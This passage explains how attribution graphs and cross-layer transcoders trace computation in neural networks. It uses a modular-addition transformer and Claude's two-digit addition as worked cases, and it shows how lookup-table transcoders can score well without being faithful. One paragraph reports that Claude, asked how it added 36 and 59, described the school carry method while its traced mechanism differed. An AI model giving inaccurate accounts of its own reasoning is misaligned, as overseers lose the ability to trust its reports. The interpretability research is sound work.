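The choice of f still matters there. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several versions of CLTs on an 8-billion-parameter language model. The JumpReLU version had 452 active features per token, more than intended, and left 32.2% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained. A TopK version with 360 active features per token, spread evenly over the layers, left 27.6% unexplained. Allowing the 360 to be divided unevenly between layers lowered this to 27.1%. In the JumpReLU version, 41.2% of features had not fired on about the last 8 million training tokens, against roughly 3% in the TopK versions. Two transcoders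 for the same network can therefore use quite different numbers of features, and so lead to different graphs.

### Building the graph

A replacement model is the original network with its MLP outputs swapped for the transcoders' predictions. Each layer passes slightly wrong input to the next, so errors build up. Ameisen and colleagues' largest CLT for their 18-layer research model had 10 million features, but the replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on only about half of the test prompts. They left out prompts that the original got wrong or that were very easy for it.

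For a graph, they therefore build a local replacement model, which is valid for one prompt only. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, describe the procedure in detail. Put in order, it goes like this:

1. Run the prompt, for example "20 100 =", through the original network. Record the input and output of every MLP layer, the attention weights and any normalisation factors.
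2. Insert the transcoders and compute which features are active at each token.
3. For each layer and token, subtract the transcoder's prediction from the true MLP output. Add the difference back in as a constant. This is the error node.
4. Freeze the attention weights at their recorded values. Do the same with the normalisation factors, by which many language models rescale the residual stream before each layer. The modular-addition network has no normalisation.
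5. Compute the edges between nodes.
6. Prune the graph, keeping the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output.
7. Group features that play a similar role.

The finished graph has nodes for the input tokens, the active features, the errors and the most likely outputs. An edge from a source s to a target t has the weight

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s\to t}$ is the linear weight between the two. Within one token and between two layers, w is the dot product from Dunefsky and colleagues. In general, it adds up every linear route from the source's decoder directions to the target's encoder direction, both along the residual stream and through attention heads. For a token or an error node, the embedding or the error itself takes the place of the activation times the decoder direction. If the target is an output, its unembedding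 direction takes the place of the encoder direction. Software finds all the edges into one target with a single backward pass, the same operation that computes gradients during training.

Pruning needs a measure of indirect influence, because a feature may matter only through other features. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If N is the resulting matrix, the total strength of all paths between two nodes is an entry of

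$$N + N^2 + N^3 + \cdots = (I-N)^{-1} - I$$

The first term covers direct edges, the second covers paths of two edges, and so on. The default keeps the nodes that together account for 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges that account for 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one five-hundredth of the edges. Because the absolute values remove signs, two large edges that cancel each other still count as influential.

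The last step, grouping features, depends on human judgement. One prompt contained the word "Digital" and had an acronym as its answer. Three features responded to "digital" in different cases and contexts, but only the initial D mattered for the answer, so Ameisen and colleagues merged the three into a "supernode". They tried to automate such decisions by clustering, but no automatic method covered all the groupings they needed.

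Features that are off do not appear in the graph. If the original network gives an answer because one feature suppressed another, the suppressed feature is missing unless the researcher thinks to add it.

### An example with three nodes

A small example has a residual stream of two numbers and a graph with two features, A and B, and one output. B is in a later layer than A.

- A has activation 2 and decoder direction (1, 0.5).
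- B has encoder direction (2, −1), a JumpReLU threshold of 2 and decoder direction (0, 1).
- The output has unembedding direction (1, 2).

The weight from A to B is 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5, so the edge is 2 × 1.5 = 3. If nothing else feeds into B, its preactivation is 3. That exceeds the threshold, so B's activation is also 3. The weight from A to the output is 1 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2, which gives an edge of 4. The weight from B to the output is also 2, which gives an edge of 6. The logit is 4 + 6 = 10.

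A therefore contributes 4 directly, and all of B's contribution also comes from A. When the edges into each node are rescaled to add up to 1, the edges into the output are 0.4 from A and 0.6 from B, and the single edge from A into B is 1. B's influence on the output is 0.6, and A's is 0.4 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.

If we halve A's activation to 1, B's preactivation falls to 1.5, which is below its threshold, so B switches off and the logit falls to 2 rather than halving to 5. The edges account exactly for the values on the original prompt, but they do not predict the result of a large change.

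### What exact edges leave open

The only remaining nonlinearities in the local replacement model are inside the features, so each feature's preactivation is exactly the sum of its incoming edges, plus a constant if the transcoder uses biases. Hanna and Ameisen note that the sum is exact only when the attention weights and normalisation factors are frozen.

The local replacement model also reproduces all of the original network's outputs on the prompt, but the error nodes guarantee this, so it is not evidence that the transcoder is right. If a transcoder had no features, its prediction would be zero, the error node would hold the entire MLP output, and the logits would still match exactly. They would also match for a bad transcoder with thousands of features.

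So the edges describe the substitute exactly. Testing whether the original network goes through the same steps, which is called mechanistic faithfulness, requires experiments on the original. However, Ameisen and colleagues point out that, with attention frozen, changing a feature is almost bound to confirm its direct edges, because the experiment and the graph use the same fixed weights. In the example above, reducing A would reduce B's preactivation almost by definition. The informative test is whether the reduction in B then has the predicted effect on whatever comes after B.

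### The standard scores

Reconstruction error measures how closely a transcoder predicts the MLP layer's output. A common version is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y-\hat{y}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y-\bar{y}\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the average output and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over inputs. An FVU of 0 is perfect, and always predicting the average gives 1. For the 10-million-feature CLT mentioned earlier, Ameisen and colleagues report a normalised error of about 11.5% with 88 active features per token. FVU treats all errors of the same size alike, whatever their effect on the answer. A large error in a direction that the unembedding ignores changes no logit, while a small one elsewhere could turn a right answer into a wrong one.

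Completeness and the replacement score are each calculated for a single attribution graph. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines completeness as the share of each node's input that comes from features or tokens rather than error nodes, averaged with more weight on nodes that influence the output more. It defines the replacement score as the share of influence on the output that traces back through features to the input tokens rather than to an error node.

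Suppose that half of A's activation in the three-node example comes from an input token and half from an error node in an earlier layer. All influence on the output passes through A, so the replacement score is 0.5. But the inputs of B and the output consist entirely of features. With the influences 1 for the output, 0.6 for B and 1 for A, completeness over these three nodes is

$$\frac{1\times 1 + 0.6\times 1 + 1\times 0.5}{1+0.6+1} \approx 0.81$$

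Completeness counts the later steps as explained even when half of the influence on the output traces back to error nodes. On one prompt in *Circuit Tracing*, completeness was nearly the same for a CLT (0.80) and per-layer transcoders (0.78), but their replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37.

In bad cases, error nodes hide almost all of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues traced a model's refusal of a malware request written in scrambled capitals. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not tell what had triggered the refusal.

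Graph scores can be high even when reconstruction error is considerable. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports completeness of about 0.95 and replacement scores of about 0.8 for open-source CLTs that leave 20% to 30% of the variance unexplained. Comparing scores between studies also requires care. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, both scores rose with the length of the conversation, for reasons that remain unclear. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses the Neuronpedia website's versions of the scores and counts only features that belong to a group as explained.

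Shabalin and Piotrowski class the replacement score, despite its name, as a measure of reconstruction. It is computed on a model with error nodes, which prevent mistakes in one layer from affecting the next. To test how well the replacement model works on its own, they recommend removing the error nodes and comparing its outputs with the original model's. Two measures for this are how often the models' top answers agree and the KL divergence, which measures how much their probabilities for all possible answers differ.

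Good scores on all of these measures would not show which steps the original network uses. A transcoder that was a lookup table, with one feature for each pair of numbers, could score perfectly on all of them.

### Connections across prompts

An attribution graph covers one prompt, but the linear weights behind it can say something about all prompts. Ameisen and colleagues call the part of the connection that runs straight along the residual stream a virtual weight. For a feature s in layer $\ell_s$ and a feature t in a later layer $\ell_t$,

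$$V_{st} = \Big(\sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s\to\ell}\Big)\cdot W_{\text{enc},t}$$

This is the fixed dot product from Dunefsky and colleagues, extended to features that write to several layers. They also take the dot product of a feature's encoder direction with every token's embedding, which they call a de-embedding. For one feature in the language model GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", so they could guess, without looking at any text, that the feature responds to Polish and similar surnames.

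A large virtual weight may not matter. Millions of features share one residual stream, so nearly every pair has some connection, including pairs that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. A significant proportion of even the largest positive weights they examined connected features that were never active together in a sample of about 150 million tokens.

They tried to filter out the interference by taking into account how often features fire together:

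$$V_{st}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\,V_{st}$$

TWERA stands for target-weighted expected residual attribution. It multiplies each weight by the source feature's average activation, weighted by how active the target feature is, so the result is zero if the two are never active together. This made the strongest connections of an example feature much easier to understand. But it can also rank a tiny weight highly if its two features are often active together, and it misses connections through which one feature keeps another inactive. Restricting attention to a narrow task worked better. On two-digit addition, most of the connections between features made sense.

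Connections through attention are harder to state in general because their strength depends on attention weights, which change with the prompt. In the modular-addition network, a feature's effect on the logit for 7 has the same weight for every input pair, but the effect of the number 20 on a feature varies between pairs because it passes through the attention heads.

### What frozen attention hides

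Because the attention weights are frozen, the graph shows what each head copies but not why it attends where it does. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts for which this made their graphs essentially useless. In one, the text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". The model continues with "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" without showing why the model attended to that word rather than another. Another prompt is a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The model answers "B", and the graph traces this to the letter B among the options without showing how the model determined that B was correct.

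Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing part. Before a head turns its scores into weights, the score between two tokens is

$$x_q^{\top}\, W_{QK}\, x_k$$

where $x_q$ is the residual stream at the token that is looking, $x_k$ is the stream at the token it might look at, and $W_{QK}$ is a fixed matrix. If both streams are sums of features, with activations $a_i$ and $a_j$ and directions $v_i$ and $v_j$, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

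$$\sum_i\sum_j a_i\,a_j\; v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j$$

plus terms for constants and errors. Each term shows how much a particular pair of features drew the head's attention to that token. Kamath and colleagues also calculated how much each head contributed to each edge of the graph, so that they knew which heads' scores to examine.

In the Aunt Sally example, the heads that mattered attended partly to any name and partly to the name of an aunt or uncle. When Kamath and colleagues removed the features for such names from these heads' input at "Sally", the model stopped repeating the name and gave common names for aunts instead. In the multiple-choice example, the heads responded to features that mark an answer as correct.

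A drawback of this method is that the number of possible paths through attention heads between two transcoder features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. Kamath and colleagues avoided this by placing SAEs on the residual stream after every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. However, edges through an MLP layer are then no longer linear, which loses the advantage of using transcoders. They had also tried replacing the attention layers with something like a transcoder, and training SAEs on the attention outputs, but both led to larger errors.

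The sum also explains a head's attention scores, not its final attention weights. The softmax makes each token's weight depend on the other tokens' scores, so a token can gain attention only because another token's score fell. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) likewise decomposes the scores before the softmax, using directions from the heads' own query and key spaces, and measures how much of each score these directions leave unexplained.

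Another approach is to make attention simpler before tracing it. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), extra training made GPT-2 attend to fewer tokens. Covering 90% of an edge's attribution then took, on average, 16.1 times fewer token pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads. However, the graph describes the retrained model, which may work slightly differently from the original.

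The modular-addition network has only one attention layer, so the number of routes is not a problem. But its attention weights vary with the two numbers being added, and a standard attribution graph for 20 + 100 would treat those weights as constants.

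## What a graph of the modular-addition transformer could show

The known algorithm and the tracing equations together determine much of what an attribution graph of the modular-addition network would contain. The description below is derived from them, except for findings credited to named works, which are measurements.

### One layer of features

A graph for "20 100 =" has nodes for the three tokens, the features active at the equals sign, the transcoder's error and the logits. The MLP layer also runs at the positions of the two numbers, but its output there never reaches the equals sign because the only attention layer comes before it. The transcoder therefore only needs to handle the 12,769 inputs the MLP can receive at "=".

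Suppose head h gives weight $A_h$ to the first number and would write $V_h(n)$ if it looked only at the number n. With $e_i$ and $d_i$ for the encoder and decoder directions of feature i, $z_i$ for its activation and $u_c$ for the unembedding direction of answer c, the main edges are

$$20 \to i:\ \sum_h A_h\,\big(e_i\cdot V_h(20)\big) \qquad 100 \to i:\ \sum_h (1-A_h)\,\big(e_i\cdot V_h(100)\big) \qquad i \to c:\ z_i\,(u_c\cdot d_i)$$

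The position vectors and the equals sign add constants, which Dunefsky and colleagues treat as separate nodes. The numbers also have edges directly to the logits, though the network hardly uses this route.

In a graph of the modular-addition transformer, no feature feeds into another. A graph of a deeper model, such as the one traced in *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), has edges between features. An experiment on the modular-addition transformer could therefore test whether a transcoder finds the right features, but not whether circuit tracing connects features correctly across layers.

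### A worked graph for 20 + 100

The simplest case is uniform attention, where every head gives the two numbers equal weight. Take a feature that copies one of the network's periodic neurons. In suitable units, the edge from the number n to this feature is $\cos(w_k n+\phi)$, where φ is the feature's phase. Its preactivation for a and b is the sum of two edges, and a standard identity turns the sum into a product:

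$$\cos(w_k a+\phi)+\cos(w_k b+\phi)=2\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2}+\phi\right)$$

The first factor is the same for every feature at frequency k. The second contains half the combined angle, shifted by the feature's own phase.

The original network has 44 neurons at frequency 14, but five idealised features with evenly spaced phases are enough to show how the graph works. Each affects answer c in proportion to $\cos(w_k c+2\phi)$, following the rule that the output phase is twice the input phase. For 20 + 100, the edges are:

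| Phase | From 20 | From 100 | Activation | To 7 | To 8 | To 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | −0.99 | −0.77 | off | | | |
| 72° | −0.44 | −0.85 | off | | | |
| 144° | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.96 | −0.48 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| 216° | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.88 | 1.72 | 0.68 | −1.69 |
| 288° | −0.17 | 0.37 | 0.20 | −0.19 | −0.17 | 0.19 |
| Total | | | | 1.04 | 0.76 | −1.04 |

The totals come from unrounded values. On this circle, the answer 3 is almost opposite 7, and 8 is an eighth of a turn from 7. The totals follow the expected wave closely, and the other four frequencies would separate 7 from 8 much further.

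This graph is correct by construction, but it would be easy to misread. No node represents mark 98, the combined angle, which exists only in the totals. Two of the three active features lower the logit for 7, the right answer, so a researcher who looked at either one alone might conclude that it works against the answer. The features with phases 0° and 72° are missing because they are inactive.

Merging the three active features into one supernode would solve the problem, because their combined edges to the logits form the wave. But Ameisen and colleagues generally want the members of a supernode to affect later nodes with the same sign. A researcher who followed that rule would separate the features that do the computation together.

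Groups like this occur in trained networks. Zhong and colleagues listed the weights of a network without attention, in which 44 hidden units take input from the first circle. If (x, y) is the sum of the two numbers' positions on that circle, one unit computes ReLU(0.530x − 1.135y + 0.253), and the others use the same formula with different weights. Along one output direction, the weighted sum of all 44 units was close to $8\cos(2t+2)$, where t is half the combined angle, so the doubled angle appeared in the sum, as in the five-feature example.

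### One prompt gives one point on each curve

A real graph would not have the phase column in the graph above, and it would not show that all five features have frequency 14. For the feature at 216°, it would show edges of 0.88 from 20 and 1.00 from 100.

Those two numbers are consistent with every possible frequency. A wave at a given frequency has an adjustable height and phase, and two points determine both unless they are exactly half a turn or a full turn apart. Different numbers are never spaced this way because 113 is an odd prime, so exactly one wave at each of the 56 frequencies passes through both points. At frequency 35, that wave has height 1.23 and phase −26°.

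The two waves give different values on other inputs. With 21 in place of 20, the edge would be 0.30 if the feature has frequency 14 and −1.12 if it has frequency 35. A third number can therefore rule out most frequencies, provided that the feature follows a single wave. Checking that assumption requires running all 12,769 input pairs, which takes little compute.

A sweep produces an operand plot, a grid with one cell for every pair of operands. Ameisen and colleagues drew such plots for the features that a language model uses to add two-digit numbers. The plots describe the features completely on that restricted set of inputs. They had first labelled the features from text examples, and reported making many mistakes. For instance, they thought a feature detected any sum ending in 5, when it was for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

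For the idealised neuron, a coarse operand plot looks like this, with the numbers arranged by angle instead of by size:

| $w_k a+\phi$ \ $w_k b+\phi$ | −120° | −60° | 0° | 60° | 120° | 180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **−120°** | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **−60°** | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **0°** | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| **60°** | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **120°** | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
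| **180°** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The active region is a diamond that covers half the plot. If the numbers run from 0 to 112 in the usual order, a neuron at frequency 14 repeats the diamond 14 times in each direction, for a total of 196 diamonds.

A two-dimensional Fourier transform gives the frequencies. It rewrites the operand plot f(a, b) as a sum of waves, each with one frequency in a and another in b:

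$$f(a,b)=\sum_{k_a=-56}^{56}\ \sum_{k_b=-56}^{56} F_{k_a,k_b}\; e^{2\pi i (k_a a+k_b b)/113}$$

*The Local Interaction Basis* uses this transform to label features in a modular-addition transformer, because most of the coefficients F tend to be zero. The coefficients can be calculated exactly for the idealised neuron. Apart from a constant, the largest terms are waves in a and b, each with strength 0.5. The next largest are waves in a + b and a − b, each with strength 0.27. The neuron therefore carries the sum that the network needs, but it carries the difference just as strongly, and a and b individually more strongly still.

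When the network adds up the whole group with the right output weights, the wave in a + b remains, and the waves in a − b and in a or b alone cancel. A plot of the group's combined output should show diagonal stripes, because pairs with the same sum get similar values. *Neel's Modular Arithmetic Model*, a page of working notes on the original network, suggests plotting these stripes directly, before applying any transform. In a Pizza, the stripes would fade wherever a and b sit on opposite sides of the circle.

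Some measured plots agree with the idealised neuron. *Assign and Add* (2026) plots one neuron's preactivation for every pair of numbers and finds a near-perfect match with a theoretical wave pattern at frequency 11. But *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports that networks made only of ReLU layers learned input weights close to square waves, which jump between two values. In those networks, the diamonds would look more like squares, and the transform would show a weaker wave at three times the main frequency, which a researcher could easily mistake for another key frequency.

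A researcher can also find the frequencies from the virtual weights, without running any prompts. The dot products of a feature's decoder with all 113 unembedding directions form a wave in c. On the input side, the usual de-embedding leaves out the attention heads, so the researcher has to apply each head's transformation to the embeddings first. This gives one curve per head.

### Multiplication inside attention

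If attention is uniform, the ReLU does all the multiplying. In a faithful graph, this multiplication happens inside the features, so the sweep can reveal it. If the attention heads also multiply, part of the computation happens in the attention weights, which circuit tracing freezes.

Nanda and colleagues fitted the weight that each head gives to the first number with a formula:

$$A_h \approx \tfrac12+\alpha_h(\cos w_k a-\cos w_k b)+\beta_h(\sin w_k a-\sin w_k b)$$

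The fits explain between 97.9% and 99.1% of the variance. With their coefficients, the formula gives these weights on the first number:

| Head | Frequency | 20 + 100 | 21 + 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 42 | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 52 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 42 | 0.85 | 0.47 |

Changing 20 to 21 makes head 0 switch from an almost even blend of the two numbers to the first number alone. So the first number affects how much of the second number the head passes on. In the graph for 20 + 100, the weights in the table are fixed numbers inside the edges, and no arrow runs from 20 to the edge that starts at 100. The graph for 21 + 100 has different edges but doesn't show why they changed.

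The multiplying part of a head's output is $(A_h-\tfrac12)(V_h(a)-V_h(b))$. Freezing $A_h$ makes the first factor a constant, so the product looks like ordinary addition. For head 2 on 20 + 100, the constant is −0.25. If only heads 0 and 2 multiply, as Nanda and colleagues concluded, the graph would hide some of the multiplication at frequencies 35 and 52 and none at 14, 41 and 42. In a pure Clock that multiplied only in its heads, the graph would hide all of the multiplication.

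This gap is easier to fill in this network than in a language model. The attending token is always the equals sign, so each head's score for a number depends only on that number, and a list of 113 scores describes each head. Nanda and colleagues found that a single wave explains between 92% and 99% of the variance in each list. The softmax then converts the difference between two scores almost linearly into an attention weight. Replacing it with a straight line slightly improved the network's loss, from 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.12 × 10⁻⁷. A researcher could therefore add the missing arrows by hand, from both numbers to each head's attention weight.

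### What a single feature can detect

With uniform attention, a feature in the graph that fires above a fixed threshold cannot be a feature for the answer, such as "the sum is 7", or for a particular pair of inputs, such as 20 and 100.

The first limit holds because a feature's average preactivation is the same for every sum. Among the 113 pairs that add up to 7, every number appears exactly once as a and once as b, and the same is true for every other sum. Uniform attention adds the two numbers' contributions, so the averages are equal. If the preactivation exceeds the threshold for all pairs that add up to 7, the average does too, so the feature must also fire on at least one pair for every other sum. Ameisen and colleagues derived a related limit for language models, the "parallelogram constraint". A feature that fires on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must also fire on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so it cannot fire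 only when the sum is 5. They say this is why their graphs contain intermediate features between the two numbers and the sum.

The limit on pairs follows from a midpoint. With uniform attention, swapping a and b changes nothing, and the MLP layer's input for (a, b) is exactly halfway between its inputs for (a, a) and (b, b). A preactivation is a linear function of the input plus a constant, so for any feature i,

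$$p_i(a,b)=\tfrac12\big(p_i(a,a)+p_i(b,b)\big)$$

An average cannot exceed both of the numbers it averages, so a feature that fires on 20 + 100 must also fire on 20 + 20, 100 + 100, or both.

A feature could, however, respond to a single pair of equal numbers, such as 20 + 20. Suppose it gives each number the score that number would get on the five circles if 20 were the right answer, and adds the scores for a and b. The total is 10 for 20 + 20 and at most 7.59 for any other pair, so a threshold of 8 singles out 20 + 20. Only the 113 pairs of equal numbers could each have a feature of their own.

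The midpoint argument depends on reading the answer at the equals sign. In their main experiments, Zhong and colleagues gave the network only the two numbers and read the answer at the second one. The second number's embedding then also reaches the MLP layer along the residual stream, so the layer's input differs between (20, 100) and (100, 20). A feature could give the first number a score for being 20 and the second a score for being 100, and with a threshold of 8 it would activate only for (20, 100). Zhong and colleagues found very similar algorithms when they added an equals sign, but the two formats allow different transcoders.

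Learned attention also weakens the argument, but only if there are several heads. A single head always produces a blend of $V_h(a)$ and $V_h(b)$, so the result lies on the straight line between the outputs for (a, a) and (b, b), and a preactivation there cannot exceed the larger of the values at the two ends. With several heads, the proportions can differ between heads. If one head passes on mostly 20 and another mostly 100, their sum can lie off the line, where a threshold might separate it from both ends. The proportions do differ in the original network, where the weights are 0.51 for head 0 and 0.25 for head 2.

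Which pairs a feature can single out depends on the trained weights. A feature with a fixed threshold can single out a pair only if that pair's input lies outside the smallest convex region containing the inputs of all the other pairs. A researcher could check this for every pair in a saved copy of the network before training any transcoder. The limit on sum detectors is also looser, because heads that multiply can give the MLP layer an input whose average depends on the sum.

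### A lookup table with the same outputs

A TopK transcoder escapes the midpoint argument even with uniform attention, because its features compete with one another instead of each passing a fixed threshold. With k = 1, only the feature with the highest preactivation is active. Store one MLP input $x_i$ per feature and set the preactivations to

$$p_i(x)=x_i\cdot x-\tfrac12\lVert x_i\rVert^2$$

This equals $\tfrac12\lVert x\rVert^2-\tfrac12\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2$, so the winner is the feature whose stored input is nearest to x. On a stored input, the winner's activation is $\tfrac12\lVert x_i\rVert^2$. If its decoder is the MLP layer's output for that input divided by that activation, the reconstruction is perfect. The only unusual part of this construction is the constant in each feature's encoder. Real TopK transcoders also have one, such as those in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept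 Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026), though they use k = 1,024.

Since the order of the numbers makes no difference, the table needs one feature for each unordered pair:

$$\frac{113\times 114}{2}=6{,}441$$

Pairs can't share entries to make the table smaller, because different pairs always have different midpoints on a circle with an odd number of marks. The table is about 50 times as wide as the residual stream, so it is too large for a dictionary 32 times as wide (4,096 features) but fits in one 64 times as wide (8,192 features). A table for k = 2 could use two copies of every feature, which would double its size.

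The alternative is a transcoder that copies the 512 neurons, with their input weights as encoders and their output weights as decoders. Both reproduce the MLP layer's output exactly on every pair:

| | Copied neurons | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Features | 512 | 6,441 |
| Features active per input (L0) | about 256 | 1 |
| Stored numbers | about 132,000 | about 1.66 million |
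| Operand plot of a feature | repeated diamonds | one pair, in both orders |

The figure of 256 assumes idealised neurons, which are active on half of all pairs. On the standard scores, the table has the same error as the other transcoder and is much sparser. Its graph would also be easier to read, with a single feature between the two numbers and the answer. It would have no error node to lower the completeness or replacement score. A researcher who chose between the transcoders by these scores would choose the table, even though only the other transcoder follows the network's algorithm.

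The sparsity penalty for CLTs would also favour the table. Because the penalty levels off, one large contribution is penalised less than several smaller ones that add up to the same output, so no exact reconstruction has a lower penalty than the table. With uniform attention, only the midpoint argument rules out a JumpReLU transcoder becoming this table, since the training loss does not discourage it.

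Counting stored numbers would reverse the ranking, because the table holds about seven times as many numbers as the network has parameters. Yip and colleagues apply a similar standard to explanations when they object that listing the MLP layer's behaviour for every input compresses nothing and gives little insight.

Finding the key frequencies would not rule out a table. Each of its features writes the MLP layer's output for one pair, and that output contains all five frequencies. The virtual weights from the feature for 20 and 100 to the 113 answers would look like

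$$\sum_k \alpha_k\cos(w_k(120-c))$$

or the Pizza version of it, with the correct peak at 7. The encoder, which is a stored input, also contains the key frequencies. A copied neuron has only one main frequency in its weights, so the telling sign is whether the frequencies are separate or mixed. The sweep shows the difference even more clearly. The transform of a copied neuron's operand plot has a few strong terms, while that of a table feature is spread over the whole range of frequencies.

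Another way to detect a table is to train the transcoder on some of the pairs and test it on the rest. A table would have no entry for the held-out pairs, so it would return the output for a neighbouring pair, which usually has a different sum. A transcoder that had recovered the neurons would still reconstruct the right output. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that even a CLT with zero error on its training data may compute a different function from the model, and that the difference would show up on unusual inputs. They hope training on broad data reduces this risk. Training on all 12,769 pairs would leave none for the test, so the researcher would have to hold some back from the start.

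## The case that attribution graphs find real mechanisms

Because the standard scores cannot rule out a lookup table, researchers who trust attribution graphs rely mostly on interventions. They treat a graph as a hypothesis and test it on the original network.

### From graph to experiment

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used a CLT with 30 million features to trace Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. For one prompt, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph had a path from features for Dallas to features for Texas and on to the answer, Austin. To test the middle step, they suppressed the Texas features in Claude and switched on features for California, found with a similar prompt about Oakland. Claude then answered "Sacramento".

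This procedure is general, not designed for questions about capitals. Early research on circuits usually began with a guess about one task and needed experiments built for that task. A CLT needs training only once, on general text, and researchers can then use it to draw a graph for any prompt and take their guess from the graph. Lindsey and colleagues also labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects of interventions, so they could not adjust the description to fit the results.

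"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" estimates that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts tried, and the cases it describes are successes. It presents them as proof that certain mechanisms exist in certain contexts, which leaves open how common those mechanisms are.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

The addition study is the closest of these cases to the modular-addition network. Ameisen and colleagues used the prompt "calc: 36+59=" and then the other 9,999 prompts that add two numbers from 0 to 99 in the same format. Claude 3.5 Haiku got all 10,000 right. Their smaller research model got 98.6% right and had similar but less precise features.

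The graph for 36 + 59 contains several kinds of features. In the labels, an underscore stands for any digits and a tilde means "approximately".

| Kind of feature | Example | Periodic? |
|---|---|---|
| Last digit of one number | _9 | Yes, every 10 |
| Rough size of one number | ~59 | No |
| Lookup on last digits | _6 + _9 | Yes, every 10 in both numbers |
| Lookup on rough sizes | ~36 + ~60 | No |
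| Rough size of the sum | sum ~92 | No |
| Last digit of the sum | sum = _5 | Yes, every 10 |
| Last two digits of the sum | sum = _95 | Yes, every 100 |

These features form parallel paths. On one path, the last digits 6 and 9 activate a lookup feature, which activates the feature for sums that end in 5. On another, the rough sizes of the two numbers activate a feature for sums near 92. A third path works at intermediate precision. The paths combine in the last layers to produce 95, which ends in 5 and is close to 92.

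The connections also make sense beyond this one prompt. Features that promote numbers ending in 5, for example, receive input from the lookup features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8. Nikankin and colleagues had earlier found similar rules of thumb by studying neurons in language models, without using transcoders.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. They traced the answer again with this longer prompt and found the same kinds of features as before. A researcher who had looked for the school method, or believed Claude's explanation, would have reached a different conclusion from the one the graph supports.

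The periodic features differ from the waves in the modular-addition network. A feature for numbers ending in 6 spikes once every ten numbers, a pattern that combines a constant and five waves with periods of 10, 5, 3⅓, 2½ and 2. Most neurons in the modular-addition network follow mainly one wave. That network also could not have an exact counterpart of the last-digit features, because its modulus, 113, is prime and can't be divided evenly into shorter repeating cycles.

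Kantamneni and Tegmark found evidence of a Clock algorithm in language models. Ameisen and colleagues regard their own features as essentially high-precision and low-precision versions of that method. But some important features, such as those for numbers that start with 9, cannot be described by waves. Ameisen and colleagues also found less important features that were roughly periodic and hard to interpret, and suggested that these might be artefacts of an underlying periodic representation.

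### What happened when they intervened

To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues negated the activations of one group of features at a time. They held the altered MLP outputs fixed over a range of layers, then ran the rest of the original model with its attention weights frozen.

| Group reversed | Effect on Claude |
|---|---|
| _6 | Answers 98. The last-digit path weakens and the feature for sums near 92 stays mostly intact |
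| _9 | Answers 91 |
| Rough size of either number | The rough-size path weakens and the last-digit path does not |
| Lookup for _6 + _9 | Spreads its answer over a range of 5 |
| sum = _95 | Spreads its answer over a wider band |

The best evidence here is the separation between the two paths. Reversing features could disrupt the last digit and the rough size separately, as the graph predicted. If the features only reflected general confidence in the answer 95, reversing any of them should have weakened both.

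The specific wrong answers are weaker evidence. The 98 looks as if Claude had added 9 to itself, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. By the same logic, reversing _9 should have produced an answer ending in 2, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but Claude answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such numbers.

Lindsey and colleagues then found the lookup feature for _6 + _9 active in text that contained no written sums. In a table of astronomical measurements, it was active where a period of about 39 minutes started at minute 6 and so would end at minute 45. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's founding, gives the publication year, 1995. When they replaced the feature with the one for _9 + _9, Claude's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

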